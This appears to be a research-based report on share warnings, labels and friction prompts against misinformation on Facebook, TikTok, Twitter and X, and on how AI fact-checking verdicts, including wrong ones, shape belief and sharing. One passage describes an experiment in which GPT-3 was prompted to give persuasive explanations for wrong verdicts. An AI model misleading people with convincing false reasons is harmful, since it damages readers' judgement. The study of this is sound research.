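In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) describe how Facebook, their employer, built its version. If a user presses "Share" on the salt-water post, a panel first appears with a short message and two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". "Continue" opens the usual window, where the user can add a comment and publish. "Go back", or a click anywhere outside the panel, cancels the share.

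Facebook showed such panels on articles that fact-checkers had reviewed, on news more than 90 days old, and on posts that mentioned COVID-19 or vaccines. Only the panels on fact-checked articles are share warnings in the strict sense. Old articles and posts about vaccines may be accurate, and the panels on them only give context.

The company's research had found that users wanted it to do more about harmful content but also wanted to judge information for themselves. Demotion meets only the first wish, because users can't see it happening. A panel that appears when they are about to share shows them the concern and leaves the decision to them.

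### Facebook's test

Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues tested the panel on links about COVID-19. They split users into two equal groups and showed only one group the panel, which gave basic facts about the linked website and pointed to Facebook's COVID-19 information centre. A program picked out these links for the panel by searching for certain patterns of words, with 98% accuracy. It did not judge whether the links were true.

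Users cancelled 45.82% of the shares that the panel interrupted. They pressed "Go back" on 4.51% of interrupted shares, so about nine in ten cancellations were clicks outside the panel. People commonly click outside a pop-up to dismiss it, and some of these users may have expected to continue sharing or may have pressed "Share" again a moment later. Users therefore probably reconsidered between 4.51% and 45.82% of the interrupted shares.

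The panel also became less effective with repetition. Among people who saw it at least ten times, the cancel rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewings, and most of the drop came within the first five. These people shared links about COVID-19 unusually often, so they may not be typical.

The comparison between the two groups is more informative. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues counted views of posts that independent fact-checkers had marked as misinformation.

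| Change in the group with the panel | All views | Views of confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Views of confirmed misinformation fell about twelve times as steeply as views overall, and about eight times as steeply among health links. The panel's effect thus seems to have been selective, although it appeared on both true and false links.

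It is not obvious why people who saw the panel came across less misinformation. A share warning should mainly protect the sharer's friends, who never see the post. But Facebook assigned individual viewers to the two groups, so people in both groups presumably had friends in each, and fewer shares by those friends would have reduced misinformation in both groups' feeds about equally. The difference must have had another cause. Perhaps the feed shows people more of what they share, so someone who stopped sharing doubtful health links also saw fewer of them. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues don't explain the mechanism and left the effect on friends for later work. If that effect is real, the table understates the total benefit.

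### TikTok's test

TikTok's warning, which product manager Hernandez announced in early 2021, does depend on a judgement about the post. When fact-checkers review a video but can't reach a conclusion, TikTok adds a banner and notifies the creator. Anyone who then tries to share the video sees a reminder that it is unverified and chooses between "cancel" and "share anyway".

In TikTok's test, viewers shared such videos at a 24% lower rate, and likes fell by 7%. *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, by Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the prompts, adds that the 24% is relative to a control group. The comparison makes the figure an estimate of cause and effect, but neither company gives a sample size or a margin of error, and both had an interest in a good result.

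The test covered the banner and the pop-up together. Only people who press "share" see the pop-up, so it can't explain most of the fall in likes, and the banner must have discouraged some likes. The banner probably discouraged some shares too, which would mean the pop-up accounts for less than the full 24%.

Fact-checkers had failed to confirm these videos, often because events were still unfolding, and some may have turned out to be true. The test shows that users respond to the word "unverified", but it can't show whether they became better at choosing what to share.

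### Abandoned shares in Europe

Platforms that have signed the EU's code on disinformation publish figures on their warnings every six months. In the second half of 2025, 31.26% of users in the EU who saw TikTok's pop-up did not go on to share the video. National rates ranged from 25.89% in Croatia to 36.23% in Spain. TikTok put the unverified label on only 9,115 videos posted in the EU during those six months.

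Meta's report on Facebook for the same period gives higher and more varied rates for warnings based on fact-checkers' ratings. Users did not complete 49.5% of attempted reshares in Germany, 57.8% in France and 28.7% in Romania. Meta gives no average for the EU. Its rate of 100% for Liechtenstein probably reflects only a few attempts.

| Figure | What triggered the warning | What the platform counted | Result | Comparison group |
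|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's test | Any link about COVID-19, found by software | Interrupted shares that users cancelled | 45.82% | None for this figure |
| TikTok's test | Fact-checkers couldn't confirm the video | Change in the rate of sharing | −24% | Yes |
| TikTok, EU, late 2025 | Fact-checkers couldn't confirm the video | Users who saw the pop-up and didn't share | 31.26% | None |
| Facebook, EU, late 2025 | Fact-checkers' ratings, extended by software | Attempted reshares that users didn't complete | 28.7% to 62.4%, by country | None |

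The last two rows don't show that Facebook's warnings work better than TikTok's, because Meta counts attempts to share and TikTok counts users. Someone who backs out twice and shares on the third try adds two abandoned attempts to Meta's figure but may add none to TikTok's. The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Portugal had the highest rate in the EU on Facebook, at 62.4%, but a slightly below-average rate on TikTok, so a national readiness to heed warnings can't fully explain the differences.

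More basically, all these rates include people who would have abandoned the share without a warning, because they pressed the button by accident, couldn't find the friend they had in mind or changed their minds. Suppose that 1,000 people press "share" on the salt-water post, a warning appears, and 310 of them don't share it. The cancel rate is 31%, however many of them would have dropped out anyway. If 100 would have, the warning reduced shares from 900 to 690, a fall of 23%. If 300 would have, it reduced them from 700 to 690, a fall of about 1%.

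The cancel rate can also understate how much a platform's warnings deter sharing. If a banner on the post has already put off hesitant users, those who still press "share" are determined, and few of them will cancel. Improving the banner could therefore lower the cancel rate. The rate also doesn't show how many people cancel at the warning and send a screenshot instead.

To measure the effect of a warning, a platform has to withhold it from a random group of users and count completed shares in both groups. Facebook and TikTok have run tests of this kind, so they could publish such a comparison alongside the cancel rates.

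### The labels on Donald Trump's tweets

Researchers outside the platforms usually have to work without a randomly assigned comparison group, and Twitter's labels during the 2020 US election show how this can mislead. Twitter labelled more than 300,000 posts between 27 October and 11 November, according to the technology site Input, and showed people an alert before they retweeted a labelled post. Twitter chose which posts to label and did not attribute its verdicts to AI. Three studies of how labelled tweets spread came to different conclusions.

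In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared Trump's tweets that Twitter left alone, labelled, or blocked people from engaging with. Labelled tweets spread further on Twitter than unlabelled ones. Blocking engagement limited a tweet's spread on Twitter, but the blocked messages spread more than the others on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit.

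Zannettou (2021), in *"I Won the Election!"*, studied labelled tweets from many accounts, not just Trump's, and also found that they drew more engagement than unlabelled ones. Some of that engagement was hostile, since people often replied to debunk the claim or mock whoever made it.

Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022), in *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, also studied Trump's tweets, but accounted for whether each one was false. With that accounted for, labels made no overall difference to how much people shared or engaged with the tweets, whereas falsity did. But people interacted less with a tweet when its label overlapped with the tweet's words and subject, and their replies were less toxic when the label rebutted the claim more strongly.

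These results are compatible if Twitter was more likely to label tweets that were going to spread anyway, a problem known as selection. Suppose that a Trump tweet alleging election fraud would get 50,000 retweets without a label, and one about a rally would get 20,000. If Twitter labels the fraud tweets and the label cuts their retweets by a fifth, to 40,000, they will still get twice as many as the rally tweets. Anyone comparing the two may conclude that labels backfire, even though the label reduced retweets.

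Selection can also explain the results on other platforms. Twitter presumably blocked the tweets it considered most serious, and those may have been the ones people on Facebook and Reddit most wanted to discuss. Sanderson and colleagues did not claim that the labels caused the extra spread.

Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman adjusted for falsity, which removes one difference between labelled and unlabelled tweets but not the unmeasured ones, such as how newsworthy a claim was that morning. Their finding of no overall effect is therefore more credible than the raw comparisons, but the labels could still have had a modest benefit or harm.

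Comparing the same tweet before and after it is labeled creates the opposite error, overstating the label's effect. Sharing usually dies down within a day or two, so a tweet will tend to spread more slowly after a label even if the label does nothing. Timing also limits how much an effective label can reduce sharing. If a tweet collects 80% of its retweets before the label arrives, a label that halves the rest reduces the total by only 10%.

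A platform could avoid these difficulties by flagging posts as usual and then showing the flag to a random half of users. The flagged posts would be the same in both halves, so their popularity would not bias the comparison.

### More friction, the same mix of news

On 20 October 2020, Twitter also added friction by inviting everyone who pressed the retweet button to write a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". People could ignore the prompt and retweet as before. It appeared for every post, so it didn't depend on flags from AI or anyone else.

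Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while their combined total fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of the total, so the increase replaced very few of the lost retweets. Many of the additional quote tweets also showed little thought, as 45% contained a single word.

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. With the prompt in place, retweets fell by over 15% on average. The fall was no larger, and if anything smaller, for outlets that independent raters considered unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Ershov and Morales (2021) found that sharing fell more for reliable outlets. So the prompt reduced the quantity of news that people shared without improving its quality.

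In November 2020, Twitter wrote that the prompt had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing overall. By the time it withdrew the prompt on 16 December, it no longer believed that people were sharing less false information because of it, Input reported. Both positions can be defended, because if all sharing falls by the same percentage, people share fewer false posts but the proportion of shared posts that are false stays the same.

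The prompt also reduced retweets more for liberal outlets (about 20%) than for conservative ones (5%). Ershov and Morales considered other explanations, including bots, the tone of the tweets and the outlets' criticism of technology companies, and concluded that conservative users had responded less to the prompt. Similarly, college football teams' tweets lost fewer retweets if the college was in a mostly Republican county. This is useful evidence because the election can't easily explain how people shared football news.

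Some caution is still necessary because Ershov and Morales compared sharing before and after the change, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when the supply of news was also changing. They also judged the quality of news by its outlet, so they could not tell whether people had become choosier about individual stories.

*A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from a computer simulation of users sharing posts with one another. Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. A small amount of friction improved average quality when the simulated users also learned to recognise good posts. The paper suggests that a platform could interrupt some shares with a brief lesson on its community standards.

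This may help explain why Facebook's panel was selective and Twitter's prompt was not. Facebook's panel gave people information about the website they were about to share, while Twitter's prompt only asked them to write something. But simulated users benefit from a lesson because the researchers programmed them to, and real users may click past it. The randomised Twitter experiment by Guriev and colleagues offers some support from real users. Of the measures it compared, which included a plain confirmation click, making people aware of misinformation was the most effective at reducing false shares while increasing true ones.

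### Notes written by AI on X

X now lets outside developers run AI writers for Community Notes, so some notes present an AI's verdict on a post, unlike the warnings and labels discussed so far. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, cite a count by Mantzarlis that eight bots were writing half of all notes by May 2026. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, in what they describe as the first field evaluation of its kind.

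X offered the AI note-writing system only posts that enough users had already flagged as potentially misleading. One language model searched the web and X for evidence. A second determined whether each post needed a note, rejecting 29% as unlikely to mislead anyone and about 7% for lack of evidence. It then wrote notes for the posts it accepted, and each note went through automatic checks on its length, links and tone. X marked the notes as AI-written, and volunteers rated them by the same rules as any other note.

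The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers to compare them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Rated helpful, and so shown to the public | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
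| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Selection also affects the second row, this time working against the AI, which seems to have done worse. The AI could write a note only after users had flagged a post, while people could write one at any time. On posts with notes from both, two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's scoring formula pulls every note's score towards zero, more strongly when the note has few ratings.

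Li and Bakker dealt with it in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage fell to 0.066 when they grouped ratings by post, which relies more on comparing notes about the same claim. Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again scored higher, though the difference in how many would have been shown to the public was small enough to be due to chance.

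AI notes have a modest advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated them the same 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% and preferred the human note 13.2%.

Li and Bakker write that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, but in their analysis that sorts raters into three groups, the advantage was nearly 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Hegemann's study gave some reason to expect a larger advantage on the right, since Republicans responded a little better to labels credited to AI than to those from fact-checkers. However, her labels named a source without giving reasons, whereas X's raters could read the argument and see which news organisations it cited.

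Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources, and less often called them argumentative or biased. The AI did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. When raters criticized a note, they were more likely to say the post hadn't needed one if the note was written by AI, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

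Volunteers who choose to rate notes judge how helpful they are, and a persuasive note can be wrong. Li and Bakker didn't measure what happened to the posts afterwards. They cite Slaughter and colleagues (2025), who found that Community Notes reduce engagement with false posts and slow their spread, but it is still unclear whether a note marked as AI-written does this as well as a human one. About 87% of the AI notes were never shown to the public, so they can have had little effect on ordinary users.

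### What outsiders can test

Li and Bakker didn't need special permission from X, because X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring formula, and lets developers submit notes. Few other measures are so open. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that outside researchers usually can't change a platform's interface, see who viewed what, or find out how its algorithms work. Platforms sometimes invite academics to run an experiment with them, but the platforms choose the partners and the questions.

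Outsiders can still use whatever a platform offers to everyone. They can buy advertisements, as the Twitter accuracy campaigns did, or send messages to users. They can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that changes how a website looks on their screens. An extension could place a share warning over flagged posts on X for half of the volunteers and record which volunteers shared them. It wouldn't work inside a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling.

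Open platforms such as Bluesky give researchers more freedom, because outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and moderation services for the same network. Condom-Tibau and colleagues mention researchers who have already modified an app to test measures against emotional manipulation. A team could do the same for misinformation by having an AI system flag posts for all participants and showing the warning to a random half of them. The study would base a share warning on an AI verdict and record real shares to real friends, which none of the experiments above did.

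The main difficulty would be finding enough participants. If volunteers behaved like the users in Meta's experiment with accuracy advertisements, only about 65 in every 1,000 would share any misinformation in a given week. People who volunteer for a study of misinformation may well share less than most people do.

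## When the AI flags a true post or misses a false one

Most experiments so far have put warnings only on false posts. On a live platform, an AI system will also flag some true posts and miss some false ones, and people are poor at spotting these mistakes. In experiments, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines, and missing warnings made people more willing to share false ones. Warnings that were sometimes wrong had no measurable benefit.

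### How many flags are right

Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones. It correctly flags 400 false posts and misses 100. Because there are 9,500 true posts, it also wrongly flags 475 of them. Only about 46% of its flags are right, even though it classifies 94% of all posts correctly.

The low figure comes from the rarity of false posts:

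share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of posts that are false, s is the share of false posts that the detector flags, and f is the share of true posts that it flags. If half of the posts were false, 94% of the same detector's flags would be right. In many experiments, people see equal numbers of true and false posts, so a detector that looks reliable in a study could flag more true posts than false ones in an ordinary feed.

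The table shows how these numbers change as the threshold rises, using invented rates.

| Threshold | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | False posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 100 |
| Medium | 60% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 76% | 200 |
| High | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 19 | 91% | 300 |

The best row depends on what the platform does with the flag. The low threshold is useful for choosing posts to send to human fact-checkers, because flagged posts are about nine times as likely to be false as posts in general. It would be a bad basis for labeling posts "False", since most of those labels would be wrong.

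### How well current systems check claims

Published tests rarely give both rates that this calculation needs. *LiveFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on 1,390 false claims from November 2025, each paired with evidence that contradicted it. The model called 83% of them fake and three of them real. Its misses came mainly from caution, which *LiveFact* links to safeguards on sensitive geopolitical news. A platform that flagged only what the model called fake would miss about one in six of these claims. The breakdown covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how often the model would flag true ones.

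Scores can be higher on narrower tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and scored 96.2% on a development set of scientific claims. But the system used the fact that the benchmark presents its claims in pairs, and social media posts don't come in pairs.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to match PolitiFact's ratings on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the claims that belong under each label and how often it is right when it uses that label, with 1 as a perfect score. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 unaided,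 and web search brought only moderate gains.

The best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to find the right article and copy its rating. This resembles how Meta's software extends a fact-checker's rating to copies of a post, and this approach can't help with a claim that nobody has checked. The low unaided scores also exaggerate the problem for flags, because a platform doesn't need to distinguish "Mostly true" from "Half true".

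### Fact-checks from an early chatbot

To see how people respond to an AI's real mistakes, researchers have to show them verdicts an AI actually produced. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. In March 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
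|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines but also labeled 20% of the true ones false. At those rates, in a feed where 5% of posts were false, only about 19% of its "false" verdicts would be correct. The model is now very old, and 40 headlines are too few for a precise error rate, but the experiment is still useful evidence of how people respond to wrong and uncertain verdicts.

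The full experiment had 2,159 American participants. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw no fact-checks, another saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and a third could click a button to reveal the answer.

ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment. Among people who always saw them, belief discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the group without fact-checks, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.0 to 0.9. Sharing discernment hardly changed.

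Particular verdicts had clear effects that don't show in the average. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When ChatGPT gave an unsure answer about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points, and willingness to share it rose by 9.77. People also became 11 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed. But ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines and gave unsure answers about only two false ones, so the results may depend on those particular stories.

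Weighted by how often they occurred, the wrong and unsure verdicts account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost in belief discernment. The 18 correct "false" verdicts did little to offset this loss, since DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the headlines that received them.

Fact-checks by a human did much better than ChatGPT's, raising belief discernment by 18 points and sharing discernment by 9. This doesn't show that people prefer human fact-checkers, because participants were not told that a human had written the checks. One of the researchers wrote them, always gave a correct and definite verdict, and also described the publisher's reputation. The researchers added this group in 2024, a year after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to see human or ChatGPT checks.

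The human checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it could offer little of this benefit. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have known less about the true headlines because they were more recent, which they call the "breaking news problem".

Letting people choose whether to see the answers made almost no difference to average discernment. About half of the participants given this choice opened nearly all the answers, 37 of 40 on average, while the rest opened seven or eight. Similarly, about half of the users always removed Instagram's screens.

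People were 29 points more likely to believe a correctly debunked headline if they had opened ChatGPT's answer than if they hadn't. This is probably because people opened the answers for headlines they already found believable, and many kept their opinion after reading that the headline was false. If opening the answers had caused the differences in belief, discernment in this group would have fallen by roughly 15 points, but it fell by only 0.3.

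### What a missing flag suggests

Flags can also change what people think of unflagged posts. In the low-threshold example, 5% of all posts are false, but only 1.1% of unflagged posts are (100 of 9,125). A user who knows how the detector performs should therefore trust an unflagged post a little more, and that added trust extends to the 100 false posts the detector missed.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name. In the paper's mathematical model, a reader starts with some belief that a headline is true, and a rough idea of how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they make mistakes. A missing warning could mean that nobody checked the headline, or that somebody did and found it true. The second possibility makes a rational reader more confident that the headline is true.

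In one study, 5,271 American crowdworkers rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.032, while untagged headlines were rated 0.011 higher than in the group that saw no tags. Both effects were small, and the second was about a third the size of the first. Of the participants who were asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought these had been checked and verified.

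In the second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp, the researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. They told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked three quarters of the headlines. Neither experiment involved AI.

| Headline | Would consider sharing, no stamps on any headline | Would consider sharing, stamps on most false headlines |
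|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

A stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, and a missing stamp increased it by 6.4. At those rates, stamps would reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if more than about a third of false headlines had one. Three quarters had one here, so average willingness to share false headlines still fell, from 29.8% to about 21%. On a platform where users knew that few posts had been checked, they would infer less from a missing warning, and the share of false headlines that needed stamps to reduce sharing overall would probably be lower.

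The effect disappeared, and slightly reversed, when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines. People could then tell that a headline without a stamp had not been checked.

An AI system could easily add "true" labels, but if it put one on every post it didn't flag, the 100 false posts it missed in the example would all be labeled true. To avoid this, it would need a third category for posts it couldn't judge. ChatGPT's unsure answers suggest that this category may not be neutral either. Thirteen of its 15 unsure answers were about true headlines, so people who treated "unsure" as a sign of truth would usually have been right. That may be why belief in the two false headlines rose, although DeVerna and colleagues found no clear rise for the 13 true ones.

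### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared error-free and faulty versions of the same measures. They randomly assigned 1,004 Americans to simulated versions of X, TikTok or Telegram, and each person saw nine false posts and nine accurate ones. The false claims came from fact-checking websites, and the researchers decided where each warning appeared. Participants rated each post's accuracy and how likely they were to share it.

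The experiment tested five measures:

- a note from professional fact-checkers
- a similar note from other users
- "indicators", which listed suspicious features of the post, such as dramatic music, and attributed the verdict to an algorithm or a human evaluator
- an accuracy prompt, which made people rate a post's accuracy before moving on
- a video about manipulation techniques, shown once at the start

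In the flawless version, the first four appeared on all the false posts and none of the accurate ones. In the faulty version, they were missing from three false posts and appeared on two accurate ones. With the indicators, each false post that was missed also carried a message that it was probably accurate. The video had no faulty version.

The fact-checks and indicators significantly lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts when they were free of errors, while error-free user notes had a weaker effect. None of the measures had a significant effect when they contained errors. Hartwig said in an interview published by the German research centre ATHENE, *New study* (2026), that the positive effect had "disappeared completely". Participants also found the faulty versions less helpful and more annoying. The measures' effectiveness did not differ significantly between platforms.

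Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate was high for a detector, but they needed enough mistakes for people to notice among 18 posts. Even so, six of every eight warnings (75%) were right, compared with 46% for the low-threshold detector. Users see the flags but not the thousands of true posts that a system correctly leaves alone, so a detector that its engineers consider accurate may look less accurate to users than the one in this study did.

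The benefit could have disappeared while people still trusted the warnings. Three of the nine false posts had no warning, and if the comparison averaged over all nine, those three would have weakened the result even if the other warnings worked as well as before. Analyzing only the six correctly flagged posts would separate a loss of trust from the effect of the missing warnings. The groups were also small, with about 33 people for each version of a measure on each platform, so the study could have missed a modest benefit that remained despite the AI's errors.

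Even the flawless measures did not significantly reduce intentions to share false posts.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

An AI's reasons help people when its verdict is right, but they also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and then revised their ratings. About half the participants judged news headlines, and the others judged trivia. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

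| Wrong verdict on a headline | Effect of the verdict alone | Further effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|
| "False", about a true headline | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |
| "True", about a false headline | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |

Adding a reason made the damage over 40% worse, both when the AI flagged a true post and when it missed a false one. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to accept a bad argument for it.

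Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. This may have little to do with the quality of the explanations. If people's first guesses were already closer to the right answer than the wrong one, a wrong verdict could shift them further.

Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (p = .02), but the difference for true headlines was unclear (p = .13). They classed a reason as valid if the verdict would follow from it were the reason true. Suppose an AI flags the nurse's post, which correctly warned that untreated strep can damage the heart. "Most sore throats clear up on their own" is true but invalid, because it doesn't show that the nurse is wrong. "Strep bacteria can't affect the heart" is valid but false, so checking its logic wouldn't reveal the error.

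The researchers prompted GPT-3 to argue for the wrong answer and selected the better explanations, so these arguments were probably more persuasive than a system's ordinary mistakes. But current models can still put unsupported statements into an explanation. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that leading models add claims their source does not support, even when given the document. The rate was 12.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

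A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. In a small check on ten recent false claims, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that three models identified most as incorrect, but their reasoning matched human reasoning in 65% of cases for GPT-5, 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12% for Qwen3-32B. Different reasoning isn't always worse, but a platform can't judge its explanations by counting correct verdicts.

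An explanation strengthens the effect of the AI's verdict on readers whether the verdict is right or wrong, so a platform has reason to set a higher threshold for flags with explanations than for flags without them.

### One verdict seen by everyone

An AI's mistake can also spread through other people's comments. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed crowdworkers health headlines along with earlier participants' judgements and an "expert" opinion. In one experiment, some people also saw real verdicts from GPT-3.5, which was right 80% of the time, while others saw real verdicts from a simpler AI program that was right 55% of the time.

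Correct verdicts from the better system raised people's accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, and wrong ones lowered it by 0.41. The system was right 80% of the time, so the average effect is 0.8 × 0.23 − 0.2 × 0.41, or about 0.10, which matches the overall gain the researchers measured. On the same figures, a system would have to be right more than about 64% of the time to do more good than harm. The weaker system was right less often than that and brought no benefit.

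Overall, neither system clearly changed what people said they would share. But when the better system marked true news as fake, people became less willing to share it. Part of the AI's influence came through the earlier participants, who had seen the same verdicts before giving their own opinions.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. Readers judge a post one after another, each with a private impression, the AI's verdict and the conclusions of earlier readers. A source that is right with probability p provides evidence of strength ln(p / (1 − p)), and a rational reader adds up the evidence on each side.

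Suppose the AI wrongly flags the nurse's post. Each reader's own impression, right 70% of the time, has a strength of 0.85, while the AI's verdict, right 85% of the time, has a strength of 1.73. The first reader thinks the nurse is correct but sides with the AI, because 1.73 outweighs 0.85. The first reader would have agreed with the AI either way, so the second reader learns nothing from that judgement and follows the AI too. After 1,000 such readers, a large crowd seems to have rejected the post, but the only evidence against it is one mistaken flag.

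Readers have more chance to correct a less accurate AI. If the AI is right 60% of the time, its verdict has a strength of only 0.41, so the first reader goes by their own impression. If that reader agrees with the AI, the combined evidence outweighs any later reader's impression, and everyone after them follows the AI's verdict. If the first two readers both disagree with the AI, the crowd settles on the opposite verdict. If the first disagrees and the second agrees, their impressions cancel out, and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

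| Accuracy of the AI | Crowd is right when the AI is right | Crowd is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 89% | 62% |

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but in this model the crowd can no longer correct them. If readers are right 70% of the time, following the AI gives better results overall only when the AI is more than about 84.5% accurate.

Real people don't follow the AI so completely. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to 480 sequences of 11 people judging news, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People's own impressions were barely better than chance, so rational readers would always have followed the AI. But the average person gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, and about a fifth of people gave it at least as much weight.

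The AI's verdict still influenced people about as much as 3.5 earlier peer judgements when they saw it after forming their own impression, and about as much as 6 when they saw it first. When the AI was wrong, the crowds ended up well below 50% correct, compared with about 54% without an AI. A platform could therefore reduce the AI's influence by asking for users' opinions before showing its verdict. It should also avoid treating comments written after a flag as independent confirmation.

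Lu and colleagues also simulated showing different users verdicts from separate AI systems. In a crowd where some people trusted the AI too much and others too little, this raised accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI, and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. The simulation assumed that the systems made independent mistakes. Models trained on much of the same text probably share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Users who compared screens would also see the platform give contradictory verdicts on the same post.

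Another option is to call in an expert when a crowd takes a long time to agree, because in the model slow agreement is a sign the AI may be wrong. In the same mixed crowd with a strong AI, this rule triggered an expert review in only 13% of cases. People who trusted the AI too much agreed with it immediately, so many of its mistakes never reached an expert.

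## Why the same nudge can raise or lower engagement

Even a correct flag can raise or lower engagement. A blur affects whether people look at the post, and then whether they like, share or comment on it. It can make them more eager to look but less willing to engage. Total engagement depends on which effect is larger, which varies with the audience and the post as well as the blur.

### Looking and then engaging

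A user who comes across an ordinary post has to stop and read it before engaging with it. If the post is blurred, the user has to uncover it instead. This gives two simple equations:

engagement without a blur = share of users who stop to read × share of readers who engage

engagement with a blur = uncover rate × share of uncoverers who engage

Engagement here means the percentage of all users reaching the post who react to, comment on or share it. The numbers in this table are invented.

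| Invented case | Read or uncover the post | Engage, out of those | Engage, out of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Blur deters people | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Blur makes people curious | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Blur makes people curious, but its warning is persuasive | 80% | 10% | 8% |

In the last row, many more people read the false claim than if the platform had left it alone, but fewer engage with it. When 80% of users uncover the post, engagement falls below the original 10% only if fewer than 12.5% of them engage, so the warning has to deter more than three in eight of those who would otherwise have engaged.

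The model leaves out some things, including the fact that people who uncover a post are not a random sample of those who would have read it. Suppose the 30% who uncover the salt-water post include everyone who would have engaged with it anyway. A third of them would then engage, so total engagement would still be 10%, and the blur would have cut viewing by two fifths without reducing engagement.

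People can also engage with a post without uncovering it. This was possible in the Canadian experiment because the blur hid only the picture. If 5% of the people who left the cover in place shared the post, engagement in the second row would be 9.5% instead of 6%.

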